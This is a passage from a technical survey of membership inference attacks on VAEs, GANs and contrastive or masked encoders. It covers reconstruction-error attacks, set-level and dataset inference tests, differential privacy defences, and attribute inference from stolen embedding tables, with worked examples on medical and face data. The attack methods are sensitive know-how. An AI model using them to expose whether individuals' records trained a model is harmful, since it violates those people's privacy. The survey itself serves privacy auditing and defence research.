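The CIFAR-10 result is unusual because the Monte Carlo attack barely beat guessing on the VAE's blurry samples, while the attack using reconstruction error made almost no mistakes. The VAE reconstructed its training images much more accurately than other images.

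The divergence term helps explain how both can be true. It measures how narrow a region of codes the encoder assigns to a record. As a rule of thumb, a code drawn at random from the prior has a probability of about $e^{-D_{KL}}$ of landing in that region. If the divergence for some photograph were 20, that would be one draw in about 500 million, and an attacker with ten million samples would probably never get the model's best copy of it. An attacker with the encoder can find the right region immediately.

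Training length may also have contributed. The CIFAR-10 model trained for 1,200 epochs and the other two for 300, so each CIFAR-10 member was used in four times as many updates. The experiments don't separate this from the effect of the images themselves.

*Privacy Preservation in Gen AI Applications* (2025) demonstrates the same attack on a VAE trained on invented financial records, including card numbers and email addresses. Such data probably make the attack look stronger than it would be on real records. A randomly generated card number has almost no structure to learn, so a VAE can reconstruct it well only by memorising it.

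### Why VAEs leaked more than GANs

Hilprecht and colleagues concluded that VAEs are more vulnerable than GANs. GAN-Leaks also attacked a VAE, using the same 20,000 celebrity photographs as for its GANs. In the table of AUCs below, "plain GANs" are PGGAN, WGANGP and DCGAN. The first three rows use calibration, which subtracts a reference model's error, and the last row uses earlier, uncalibrated attacks.

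| What the attacker has | Plain GANs | VAEGAN | VAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 0.52–0.54 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| Latent input | 0.56–0.63 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weights of the generator or decoder | 0.55–0.68 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Discriminator (GANs), or encoder and decoder (VAE) | 0.83–0.91 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The GAN and VAE objectives handle an unusual record differently. Suppose one of the 20,000 photographs shows someone in a feathered mask. A GAN's generator can fail to reproduce it with almost no increase in its loss, because the photograph's effect on the discriminator reaches the generator only if the generator already produces something similar. In a VAE, the photograph's reconstruction term adds to the loss in every epoch until the encoder assigns it a distinctive code and the decoder learns to reproduce the mask. Chen and colleagues attribute the VAE's leakage to this term, as they did the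 VAEGAN's.

The reconstruction term ensures that some code produces a good copy of each member, but not that a randomly drawn code will. This fits the table, where the VAE's samples leak no more than those of PGGAN or WGANGP, and the VAE leaks more only when the attacker can choose codes. It also fits the later tests on tabular data, in which synthetic records from VAEs and GANs leaked about equally. The exception is MNIST, where Hilprecht and colleagues found more leakage from the VAE's samples than from the GAN's using their Monte Carlo attack.

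When the attacker has access to every part of the model, the VAE's lead over the GAN mostly disappears. On faces, attacks scored 0.90 using the VAE's encoder and decoder together and 0.91 using PGGAN's discriminator. On CIFAR-10, they scored 98.5% against the VAE and 97.6% using the GAN's discriminator, so the GAN had memorised its training set about as thoroughly. MNIST is again an exception, because the discriminator attack did no better than guessing there.

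The evidence that the reconstruction term causes the difference is indirect. The most direct test would be to train one decoder architecture on the same records with and without that term, which neither study did. Comparing VAEGAN with the plain GANs comes closest, but their architectures also differ.

### Which half carries the signal

Attacking the decoder alone gave an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for attacking the encoder and decoder together. Having the encoder can't put an attacker at a disadvantage, since they can ignore it and search the decoder directly, so the difference must come from the attack methods.

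Calibration is the most likely cause. It raised the AUC for VAEGAN's weights from 0.63 to 0.76, but Chen and colleagues don't report the VAE's AUC without it. If calibration helped the VAE even half as much, the decoder attack would have scored below 0.90 without it. The decoder attack also compared images by their features, not just their pixels, although this made little difference for the GANs.

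So the comparison can't show whether the encoder helps identify members. A fair test would also calibrate the encoder–decoder attack, using a second VAE trained on other photographs. The comparison does show that the decoder's weights are enough to identify members very well, so deleting the encoder before publishing the decoder doesn't prevent the leak.

Studies of overfitting suggest that the encoder does add something. Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, split the VAE's objective for a record into two parts:

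$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \log p_\theta(x) - D_{KL}\big(q_\phi(z|x) \,\|\, p_\theta(z|x)\big)$$

A VAE's training objective for a record can be split into two parts. The first measures how probable the record is under the decoder when the codes are random. The second measures how far the encoder's codes are from the ones that suit the record, given this decoder. A VAE can therefore do badly on new records because its decoder gives them low probability or because its encoder returns poor codes for them.

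To separate the encoder's overfitting from the decoder's, Zhang and colleagues trained a VAE on black-and-white MNIST digits for 1,000 epochs. The loss on training digits kept falling while the loss on test digits rose. They then froze the decoder and trained the encoder on the test digits, which removed the encoder's overfitting and left only the decoder's. After this change, the test loss stayed almost flat throughout training, so most of the overfitting had been in the encoder.

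*Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) also found that the encoder overfitted more than the decoder in every model it compared, though larger decoders were more prone to overfitting than smaller ones.

An overfitted encoder helps an attacker. It gives non-members ill-fitting codes, so the decoder reconstructs them worse than it could, and the attacker takes the higher error as evidence of non-membership. An attacker who instead searches for the best code reconstructs non-members better and loses that evidence. This agrees with *Assessing Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders under Membership Inference* (Bernau, Robl and Kerschbaum, 2022), in which GAN-Leaks' latent-input attack was weaker than the encoder–decoder attack on every VAE tested.

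Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, which is to train the encoder on an equal mix of real records and records generated by the VAE itself. The generated records give the encoder an unlimited supply of new examples. Their goal was better data compression and they ran no attacks, but a smaller gap between members and non-members should weaken the reconstruction attack.

*A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders* (2023) reports similar gains from training VAEs on samples from a diffusion model. This may only shift the privacy risk to the diffusion model, which also needs training data.

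### Memorising a record without overfitting

Overfitting is an average over all records, and a small average can hide a few heavily memorised ones. van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, therefore score each record separately, by asking how much less probable it would be if it had been left out of training:

$$M_i = \log P(x_i \mid \mathcal{D}) - \log P(x_i \mid \mathcal{D} \text{ without } x_i)$$

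Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the training set, and $P$ is the probability the model gives to the record, averaged over training runs with different random choices. A score of 0 means including the record in training did not change its probability, and a score of 10 means including it made the record $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as probable.

Retraining once for every record would take far too long. Van den Burg and Williams instead split the data into ten parts, train ten models, each leaving out a different part, and repeat this ten times with new splits. Of the resulting 100 models, 90 have trained on any given record and 10 haven't, and the score compares the average probabilities the two groups assign to that record.

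One MNIST experiment compared two learning rates (how far each update moves the weights). At the higher rate, the loss on training digits fell below the loss on test digits, the usual sign of overfitting, and the highest score was about 210. At the lower rate there was no such gap, but the highest score was still about 80. The digit with that score had a log-probability of about −178 under models that hadn't trained on it, which made it an extreme outlier, and −97 under models that had, which is about average for that numeral.

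The usual check compares average training and test loss, so it misses memorisation of a few records. In a hypothetical training set of 1,000 records, if 5 each gain 80 in log-probability from being included and the rest gain nothing, the average gain is 0.4, which is hard to see next to typical log-probabilities of around −100. Stopping training early doesn't fully solve the problem. At the higher learning rate, the most memorised digits already had large scores before any gap between training and test loss appeared.

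Memorised records are also hard to spot by eye or by their probability. For a VAE trained on 162,770 celebrity photographs, van den Burg and Williams called the 5% of photographs with the highest memorisation scores "highly memorized". More than half of these had log-probabilities within the range that covers the central 90% of photographs. Some of the most memorised CIFAR-10 images looked odd, but others looked ordinary.

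A common test compares each training record's distance to the nearest generated record with its distance to the nearest held-out record. The results of this test did not correlate strongly with the score.

The reconstruction attack ranks records by raw error, so a digit whose log-likelihood training has raised from −178 to −97 looks merely average. Only a comparison with models that never trained on the digit reveals that it was memorised. Calibration approximates this comparison with a single reference model. The memorisation scores also complicate the finding that decoders overfit only slightly. In principle, $\log p_\theta(x)$ depends only on the decoder, so a high score means that the decoder has memorised that record, even if its average overfitting is small.

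A score is hard to interpret on its own. The median on CIFAR-10 was 97, or about 0.03 for each of an image's 3,072 colour values. Van den Burg and Williams warn that scores from different datasets are not comparable. They ran no membership attacks, so it isn't known which scores would put a person at risk.

### Differentially private VAEs

Differential privacy limits this kind of memorisation. If training satisfies pure differential privacy with parameter $\varepsilon$, no record can have a memorisation score above $\varepsilon$. Given the score of the most memorised MNIST digit at the lower learning rate, $\varepsilon$ would have to be at least 80. DP-SGD and similar methods satisfy a looser form of differential privacy, which allows exceptions to the bound with a small probability $\delta$.

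Bernau and colleagues tested how much this protection reduces image quality. They trained VAEs on LFW photographs of the 20 or 50 most photographed people (1,906 and 2,773 images, half of them for training) and ran the reconstruction attack with 300 draws per image. They measured the distance between images with SSIM, an index that compares local brightness, contrast and structure. They scored the attack by average precision, the share of images labelled as training data that really were, averaged over all thresholds. Guessing would score 0.5. They measured quality by training a classifier to recognise the people from the VAE's generated faces and testing it on real ones.

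Without protection, the attack reached a perfect average precision of 1. The researchers then trained with DP-Adam, which, like DP-SGD, clips each record's gradient and adds noise.

- With very little noise ($\varepsilon \approx 10^8$), average precision fell to 0.75 at most and the classifier recognised 52% of test faces.
- With ten times as much noise ($\varepsilon \approx 10^5$), average precision fell to 0.6 at most and the classifier recognised 31%.
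- At $\varepsilon \approx 350$, the decoder learned to ignore the codes altogether. The classifier could only name the most common person every time.

For comparison, classifiers trained on real photographs recognised 78% of faces with 20 people and 66% with 50.

An $\varepsilon$ of $10^5$ allows one record to multiply the probability of an outcome by up to $e^{100{,}000}$, so it gives no meaningful privacy guarantee. The attack weakened because clipping and noise acted as regularisation, narrowing the gap between how well the VAE reconstructed training and test faces. The result also depends on the small training sets, of about 1,000 and 1,400 photographs. With more records, the same noise would give a smaller $\varepsilon$ and probably do less damage to the images.

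Adding noise to the photographs before training was a less effective defense. The attack on the original photographs stayed almost as strong until image quality was already poor, because the VAE could still overfit to the noisy versions.

Using a VAE to add the noise gave the best compromise. The encoder's means were limited to between −3 and 3, and its standard deviations had a set minimum, so every code contained a controlled amount of noise. The resulting faces kept their essential features but lost their backgrounds, which made them easier to classify in some settings.

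On MotionSense, a set of phone-sensor recordings of people walking, jogging or sitting, the attack had an average precision of 0.52 without any protection. Bernau and colleagues suggest that the dataset's size and the ambiguity of sensor readings led the VAE to learn general trends. However, the attack used uncalibrated reconstruction errors, so a stronger attack might have found more leakage.

### A VAE trained on cancer patients

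The most recent VAE attack comes from a competition in auditing synthetic medical data. In *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026) attacked a conditional VAE, whose encoder and decoder also receive the patient's cancer type. Each record gave the activity of 978 genes in one patient's tumour, and the larger dataset covered 4,323 patients with ten types of cancer. The attacker had only the synthetic records and a reference set of 824 real ones.

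An attacker without access to the VAE can't run the reconstruction attack but can imitate it. Tucker and colleagues trained a surrogate VAE of the same design on the synthetic patients and ran each candidate through it. They scored the candidate by its average error on the 10% of genes that the surrogate reconstructed worst, reasoning that even these genes would be reconstructed fairly accurately for a member of the training set. They compared this with a simpler score based on whether the nearest synthetic patient was closer to the candidate than the nearest reference patient was.

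| Attack, ten cancer types | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest synthetic and reference patients | 0.825 | 38% |
| Surrogate VAE's reconstruction error | 0.806 | 42% |
| Both combined | 0.840 | 48% |
| Nearest patients, after removing shared patterns | 0.895 | 60% |

The surrogate has a lower AUC than the simpler attack, and Tucker and colleagues describe it as weaker. At a 1% false-positive rate, however, it caught slightly more members, and combining the two attacks caught more still, so the copying errors contain information that the distances miss.

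The attack in the last row removes the 100 strongest patterns of variation from every record. These patterns account for about 91% of the variance and mostly reflect the type of cancer, which any good generator reproduces. What remains is more specific to each patient. If 10% of the pool were members, about 87% of the patients this attack flagged at a 1% false-positive rate would be members. This result comes from a single random split, so it is less certain than the other rows, which average over three trained models.

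These figures are far higher than the AUC of 0.55 for TVAE in the large benchmark of tabular generators. Each VAE here was trained on only about 2,160 patients, with 978 values per patient. GAN-Leaks found similar leakage (0.84) in samples from a GAN trained on 2,048 intensive-care patients, with 1,071 entries per patient.

The attack's AUC was about 0.72 on a smaller dataset of 1,089 breast cancer patients, and removing shared patterns didn't help, although a smaller dataset should have leaked more. Tucker and colleagues attribute these results mainly to the lack of a reference set for those patients. They warn that public collections of gene data are growing, so a synthetic dataset that passes an audit today may become easier to attack later.

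## Testing many records at once

Most attacks on a well-trained generator do little better than guessing whether a single record was in the training set. But often the question is whether a group of records was. A hospital may suspect that a company trained a model on the hospital's scans without permission, or one person may have uploaded 25 photographs to a service that trains on its users' pictures. If the records entered the training set together, an attacker can combine the weak evidence from each of them.

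### Why weak evidence adds up

Suppose an attack is right about each record 55% of the time, and the attacker knows that 100 records are either all members or all non-members. The attacker tests every record and takes the majority answer, breaking ties with a coin toss. If the errors are independent, the number of correct answers averages 55, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.55 \times 0.45} \approx 5$. The majority is wrong when fewer than 50 answers are correct, which is about one standard deviation below the average, so the vote is right about 84% of the time.

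| Accuracy on one record | Vote over 100 | Vote over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 66% | 90% |
| 55% | 84% | 99.9% |
| 60% | 98% | Nearly 100% |

The expected majority grows in proportion to the number of records $n$, while the random variation grows only with $\sqrt{n}$.

Correlated errors remove most of this gain. If the errors on any two records have correlation $\rho$, then $n$ records are worth only $n/(1 + (n-1)\rho)$ independent ones. With $\rho = 0.1$, 100 records are worth about 9, and the vote in the example is right only about 62% of the time. Adding more records barely helps, because any number of them is worth at most $1/\rho = 10$ independent ones. Errors correlate when the records share something that affects their scores whether or not the model trained on them. If a hundred scans come from the same machine and are equally blurry, a generator may copy all of them well, and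 the attack will make the same mistake on each one.

### The regulator's test

Hilprecht and colleagues designed their set test for regulators, citing a project in which the AI company DeepMind used British National Health Service data without an appropriate legal basis. The regulator has two sets of $M$ records, one from the training data and one from outside it, and must tell which is which. The regulator scores all $2M$ records and chooses the set that supplied more of the $M$ highest scores. This amounts to choosing the set with the higher median, so a few extreme scores can't decide the result.

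The score can be the Monte Carlo attack's share of nearby samples or the reconstruction attack's average error. The single-record version ranks the same records the same way, but its attacker doesn't know which of them belong together. The table compares the two versions for $M = 100$.

| Victim | Attack | One record | Set of 100 | Set, if records are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, 6,000 MNIST digits | Monte Carlo | 59.9% | 99.75% | 99.8% |
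| VAE, 12,000 MNIST digits | Monte Carlo | 57.1% | 94.75% | 98% |
| VAE, 24,000 MNIST digits | Monte Carlo | 50.8% | 57.5% | 59% |
| VAE, 24,000 MNIST digits | Reconstruction | 57.4% | 98.5% | 98% |
| VAE, 6,000 digits, 50% dropout | Reconstruction | 53.8% | 86% | 86% |
| GAN, Fashion-MNIST | Monte Carlo | 51.6% | 70% | 68% |
| GAN, CIFAR-10 | Monte Carlo | 51.3% | 65% | 64% |

The last column follows from the single-record accuracy $p$ by the same reasoning as the vote:

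$$\Phi\left(\frac{(2p-1)\sqrt{M}}{\sqrt{2p(1-p)}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below $t$. The prediction is close nearly everywhere, so the set test finds no new kind of leakage. It makes a small existing leak visible. The match also depends on how Hilprecht and colleagues built their sets, by drawing records at random from one dataset. A real collection from one hospital would probably have more correlated scores.

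The Monte Carlo set test was right about 75% of the time against the GAN trained on 6,000 MNIST digits. By the formula, a single-record accuracy of about 52% would be enough to produce that result, so a developer who tested this GAN one record at a time could easily conclude that its samples leak nothing.

With 24,000 digits (40% of the MNIST training data), a regulator who has only the VAE's samples does little better than guessing, while a regulator with the encoder and decoder is almost always right.

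The regulator doesn't need to know the rest of the training data. The 100 members in each test made up less than 2% of the smallest training sets, and the results hardly changed when Hilprecht and colleagues trained on different random subsets.

### The co-membership attack

A different design comes from Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Performing Co-Membership Attacks Against Deep Generative Models*. The attacker has the weights of the generator or decoder and a group of $n$ records, and knows that either all of them were in the training set or none were. Ordinary inversion would search for a separate latent code for each record. Here the attacker trains a small network $A$, with two hidden layers of 100 units, that takes a record and returns a code. Training adjusts its weights $\gamma$ to minimise the average reconstruction error over the group:

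$$\min_\gamma \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \big\|x_i - G(A_\gamma(x_i))\big\|$$

The network starts from random weights for each group and takes 1,000 gradient steps. The attacker repeats this four times, keeps the lowest error, and labels the group as members if that error is below a threshold.

The network acts as a VAE's encoder, but the attacker trains it only on the suspect records. Because the same weights produce all $n$ codes, what the network learns from one record changes the codes for the others. For example, if it finds a direction in the latent space that makes digits slant, it can use that direction to find better codes for every slanted digit in the group. Averaging the errors also reduces the influence of any one record that is unusually easy or hard to copy.

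Liu and colleagues attacked VAEs and Wasserstein GANs, which replace the usual GAN objective with one that trains more stably. They trained the models on 60,000 MNIST digits, on 25 photographs of each of 500 celebrities from CelebA, and on 10 chest X-rays of each of 100 patients. Each group of faces or X-rays contained images of one person. The figures are AUCs.

| Records in group | MNIST, GAN | MNIST, VAE | CelebA, GAN | CelebA, VAE | X-rays, GAN | X-rays, VAE |
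|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.79 | – | – |
| 32 | 0.68 | 0.82 | – | – | – | – |
| 64 | 0.92 | 0.94 | – | – | – | – |

Larger groups generally help the attacker a great deal. On MNIST, testing a single digit reveals nothing about the GAN's training set, but testing a group of 64 gives an AUC of 0.92. The dips in the VAE columns are probably noise, because Liu and colleagues split 512 members and 512 non-members into groups, leaving only eight of each kind at the largest size.

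The paper concludes that VAEs are generally more vulnerable than GANs. On digits and faces, the VAE leaked more at every group size, although the gap on MNIST had nearly closed by 64 records. On the X-rays, the GAN leaked far more (0.96 against 0.76 with eight images). The X-ray GAN had residual blocks that the VAE lacked, and 1,000 training images is few enough for either model to memorise many of them. The X-ray result is therefore weak evidence about GANs in general, but it counts against assuming that a GAN is safer for a small medical dataset.

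It also isn't clear how much the shared network contributes. Liu and colleagues compared it with a separate search for each record, but only on single records, because separate searches can't share information. An attacker could, however, average the errors from separate searches. If the errors are independent and roughly Gaussian, averaging $n$ of them turns a single-record AUC of $a$ into $\Phi(\sqrt{n}\,\Phi^{-1}(a))$. The separate search against the MNIST GAN had an AUC of 0.57, which would become about 0.92 with 64 records, the same as the co-membership attack. This estimate is rough (a starting AUC of 0.55 would give 0.84), but it suggests averaging might explain most of the gain.

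Based on further tests on MNIST, Liu and colleagues suggest that a model needs about $1{,}000n$ training records to keep the AUC of an attack with groups of $n$ at or below 0.75. An AUC of 0.75 still means considerable leakage. By this rule, a service whose users each contribute 20 photographs would need 20,000 in total.

### The comparison set in an audit

A high score alone doesn't prove that a company trained on someone's data. The regulator's test compares the suspect set with a set that the model certainly didn't train on, and uses the difference as evidence. The co-membership attack also needs such records to set its threshold, because without them there is no way to tell what counts as a low error.

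Pooling amplifies any difference between the two sets, even one unrelated to training. Suppose a company never used a hospital's scans, but the hospital's machine produces slightly cleaner images than the machine used for the comparison set, so the company's model copies them slightly better. If this bias alone gave a single-record accuracy of 52%, a regulator testing 1,000 scans in each set would wrongly accuse the company 96% of the time. Larger sets would make a false accusation even more likely.

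The test also cannot return "neither". If the model trained on neither set and the two are perfectly matched, the regulator still picks the suspect set half the time. Hilprecht and colleagues propose repeating the test on different subsets to establish statistical significance. This protects against chance, but a difference between the sets, such as a cleaner scanner for one of them, would bias every repetition in the same direction.

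Newer tests of this kind, usually called dataset inference, replace the forced choice with a statistical test of whether the suspect records score higher on average than a comparison set. *CDI* (Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues, 2024) applied one to large diffusion models. The best attack on single images identified at most 5.6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate. The set test reached significance at the 1% level with 70 images for the most exposed model and needed 6,000 for the least exposed. It gave no false positives when both sets contained only non-members, but the sets came from the same collection of test images, so this check couldn't show the effect of a mismatch between them.

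In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) needed between 20 and 900 clips to test sound generators. They note that most of the generators require more clips than a single artist is likely to have.

A mismatch can arise even when the claimant is careful. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (Zhao, Maini and colleagues, 2025), the researchers randomly split one blogger's posts into three groups and fine-tuned a language model on the first. They then compared the second group, which the model had never trained on, with the third. In every configuration, the test wrongly identified the second group as training data, with $p$-values of 0.002 or less, even though a classifier could barely tell the two groups apart (AUC 0.52 to 0.59). Part of the reason may be that the test counted each passage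 as independent evidence, although the researchers took between 5 and 25 passages from each post, and passages from one post share a topic and vocabulary. They also warn that a dishonest claimant could choose the comparison set to incriminate an innocent developer.

One method is to generate the comparison set artificially and correct for the remaining differences. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, found that collections of about 2,000 texts gave this method too little data. Across the three methods they tried on language models, only 201 of 335 results were correct.

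Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data*, also use artificial non-members, but they estimate what fraction of a collection the developer used, so they don't have to assume that either all the records were used or none were. With 1,000 images, the average error was roughly 6 to 13 percentage points for four image generators and 22 to 28 for a diffusion model. They didn't test collections with no members, so the experiments don't show what fraction the method would estimate if the developer had used none of the records.

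Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove*, argue that no comparison set can fully solve the problem. To measure how often a test wrongly identifies disputed data as training data, an auditor would have to retrain the model without that data, which is impossible when the rest of the training set is unknown. Even an author's unpublished drafts are a poor comparison, because publication changes what other people write. A model that never trained on the Harry Potter books would still learn the name from fan pages and reviews.

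One recommended approach is for data owners to plant evidence before releasing their data. The owner makes up 1,000 random records, picks one at random and adds it to the data. A model that wasn't trained on the planted record has at most a 1% chance of scoring it among the top 10 of the 1,000. This limit follows from the owner's random choice, so it requires no assumptions about the model or its other training data, provided the planted record doesn't influence anything else the developer collects. The method needs only a score for each candidate, so a VAE's reconstruction error would work. It can't help an owner who has already released the data without a planted record.

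## The encoder alone: what the latent codes of real records reveal

Someone who has a VAE's encoder but not its decoder can't run the reconstruction attack, because they have no reconstruction to compare with the record. What they can learn depends on whether they can query the encoder or have codes it produced earlier.

Suppose a hospital runs an encoder that turns heart recordings into short vectors, which other programs use to find similar patients or predict disease. Outsiders who can send in a recording and receive its vector already have the recording, but they may be able to tell whether the hospital trained the encoder on it. Someone who steals a table of patients' vectors without the recordings may be able to work out a patient's sex or diagnosis, or reconstruct an approximate copy of the recording. This can happen even to patients who weren't in the training set, because an encoder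 trained only on public data, or with differential privacy, can still produce revealing vectors for new patients.

An attacker with both the table and access to the encoder can encode their own recordings and train a second network to reconstruct them from the resulting vectors. They can then apply that network to the stolen table.

Most of the direct evidence on encoders comes from models that are not VAEs.

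### Membership from a queryable encoder

*EncoderMI* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) attacks image encoders trained by contrastive learning. Contrastive learning makes altered copies of each training image by randomly cropping, flipping or recolouring it, then adjusts the encoder so that copies of the same image get similar vectors and copies of different images get dissimilar ones. After many epochs, copies of a training image get more similar vectors than copies of a new image.

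The attacker makes ten altered copies of the candidate image, uses the encoder to turn each into a vector, and computes the cosine similarity of all 45 pairs. A classifier then uses these 45 numbers to predict whether the image was in the encoder's training set. To train the classifier, the attacker trains a shadow encoder on their own images, so they know which images it was trained on.

The researchers trained each target encoder on 10,000 images for 1,600 epochs and tested the attack on equal numbers of training and non-training images. On CIFAR-10, the attack was right 86% of the time when the attacker didn't know the encoder's architecture, its training method or the kind of images it was trained on, and 91% when they knew all three. On Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, the figures were 89% and 96.5%. Averaging the 45 similarities and applying a threshold worked nearly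 as well on CIFAR-10 (82% to 87%). Smaller training sets leaked more. Stopping training earlier weakened the attack but also made the vectors less useful for classifying images.

Attacks designed for classifiers, which treated a single vector as a list of confidence scores, did no better than guessing. *When Better Features Mean Greater Risks* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that a single vector can be enough to attack some contrastive encoders. The attack uses only the vector's length, or more generally its $p$-norm, and needs fewer queries. The paper also compared successive versions of one training method, MoCo, and concluded that the versions that extract better features leak more.

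The best-known encoder that Liu, Jia and colleagues attacked was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images. Their attack was 66% to 75% accurate, but this result is hard to interpret. CLIP's training set is private, so the "members" were images from Google and Flickr searches that OpenAI might have collected. To get images that were certainly not in the training set, the researchers joined pairs of images side by side. Random crops of a joined image often show different halves, so their vectors would probably be less similar than those of crops from an ordinary photograph, even if CLIP had memorised nothing.

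### Heart recordings from five cohorts

The 2026 study *Membership Inference Attacks Expose Participation Privacy in ECG Foundation Encoders* tested two contrastive encoders (SimCLR and TS2Vec) and two masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of a recording. The study trained each design separately on five public collections of electrocardiograms (ECGs). It cut the recordings into overlapping windows of a few seconds, but tested whether a person's data was in the training set, not whether a particular window was.

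One attacker sees only a scalar score for each window. For a masked autoencoder, the score is the reconstruction error on the masked parts, averaged over eight fixed masks. For a contrastive encoder, it is the similarity between altered copies of the window, as in EncoderMI. The attacker takes up to 2,000 windows per person and averages the scores of the 50 that look most like training data.

The other attacker receives these vectors, often called embeddings, and must already know some of the members. They average each person's embeddings into one vector and measure its distance to the five nearest vectors of known members. A short distance counts as evidence of membership.

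The table gives AUCs. The number of people is a rough estimate from the number of windows and the typical length of a recording.

| Cohort | People | SimCLR, score | SimCLR, embeddings | Masked autoencoder, score | Masked autoencoder, embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BUTQDB (signal quality) | Up to 20 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| CHFDB (heart failure) | 12–15 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
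| LTDB (long recordings) | 6–7 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| MITDB (irregular heartbeat) | About 50 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.55 |
| SHAREE (high blood pressure) | About 130 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

The masked autoencoder in the table is the convolutional one. TS2Vec's embeddings also separated members perfectly on BUTQDB and CHFDB.

The study reports each result as an AUC, a true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate, and an "advantage", defined as the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. The advantage adds no information because it is always the reported true-positive rate minus 0.01, or zero if that would be negative. It therefore uses the intended false-positive rate, not the one the attack produced. The true-positive rate is also less reliable than it looks. Measuring a 1% false-positive rate takes at least 100 non-members, but the researchers used about as many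 non-members as members and split them between calibration and testing. Rates such as 0.333, 0.375 and 0.833 match 1 in 3, 3 in 8 and 5 in 6, so a perfect score on one of the small cohorts may mean that the attack classified only a handful of people correctly.

The researchers attribute the perfect results to small cohorts. But LTDB seems to have fewer people than either BUTQDB or CHFDB, and its embeddings leaked much less, so cohort size can't be the whole explanation.

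A more serious problem is that the non-members came from different collections than the members, because the encoders had trained on nearly everyone in a collection. BUTQDB was originally sampled 1,000 times per second and SHAREE 128 times, and converting both to 250 may leave traces that an encoder picks up. The embedding attacker compares each candidate with known members from a single collection, so the attack could succeed just by recognising the recording equipment. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that revealing which hospital contributed data is itself a privacy risk, which is reasonable if the leak comes from training. One way to check would be to repeat the attack on an encoder that had never trained on the cohort, but the study reports no such control. If that attack still reached an AUC of 1, the embeddings would reflect where a recording came from, not whether the encoder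 had trained on it.

For the masked autoencoders, by contrast, reconstruction error gave a higher AUC than embeddings in eight of ten comparisons across both designs. On BUTQDB, a service that returned only this error as a measure of signal quality would leak more than one that returned the whole embedding. But computing the error requires the decoder, so an attacker who had stolen only the encoder could not compute it directly.

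Training a small neural network on summaries of each person's scores didn't reliably help. It raised the convolutional masked autoencoder's AUC on SHAREE from 0.49 to 0.67 but lowered it on BUTQDB from 0.94 to 0.72, perhaps because there were too few people to learn from.

### What may carry over to a VAE

Both studies found leakage in what training had optimised, such as the similarity between copies for contrastive encoders and reconstruction error for masked autoencoders, although the contrastive ECG encoders leaked more through their embeddings. A VAE isn't trained to give altered copies similar codes, so EncoderMI's signal has no obvious counterpart. Its objective combines reconstruction error, which needs the decoder, with the divergence from the prior, which an attacker can compute from the encoder's output alone:

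$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_j \big(\mu_j^2 + \sigma_j^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_j^2\big)$$

An entry of the code with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing to the sum, while one with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 3.8. The divergence is therefore large when the encoder gives a record a precise and unusual code.

It isn't clear whether membership would raise or lower the divergence. Training lowers it directly for members, but memorising an unusual record requires a distinctive code, which raises it. An attacker would probably need to calibrate against a second VAE. There seem to be no published tests of membership inference from the divergence alone or the standard deviations alone. The closest is the score in *A Probabilistic Fluctuation based Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (2023), which estimates the probability a VAE assigns to a record by adding the squared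 reconstruction errors to the divergence and reversing the sign, but this also needs the decoder. The length attack of Sun and colleagues may be the easiest to adapt, because $\sum_j \mu_j^2$ is the squared length of the vector of means.

An attacker could also replace the missing decoder. Sun and colleagues describe an earlier attack on masked image encoders in which the attacker trains a shadow decoder and treats a low reconstruction error as evidence of membership. This might work well on a VAE, since the experiments found that most of the overfitting was in the encoder.

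The noise that VAE training adds to each code might reduce leakage. It does little to protect a service that returns randomly drawn codes, because an attacker can send the same record 100 times and average the results, which cuts the noise to a tenth. It does more to protect a stored table with one random draw per person, provided that the owner doesn't also store the means.

The other is the penalty for moving away from the prior, which Bernau and colleagues describe as preventing the network from memorising particular codes. But the penalty doesn't set a limit for any one record, and the average divergence caps only the average information the codes carry. Raising the penalty would lower that cap but make the reconstructions worse.

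### Attributes and copies from a stolen table

To infer a hidden attribute, an attacker needs some codes for which they already know that attribute. *Information Leakage in Embedding Models* (2020) describes the attack for text. The attacker collects a small set of embeddings labelled with, for example, the author of each text, trains a classifier on them, and applies it to an embedding whose author is unknown, without needing the text behind it.

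A VAE would probably be vulnerable to this attack when the attribute affects much of the record. A person's sex changes many pixels of a face photograph, so encoding it greatly improves the reconstruction. Encoding a single yes-or-no diagnosis among a thousand entries may improve the reconstruction too little to justify the extra divergence, unless other entries depend on the diagnosis too.

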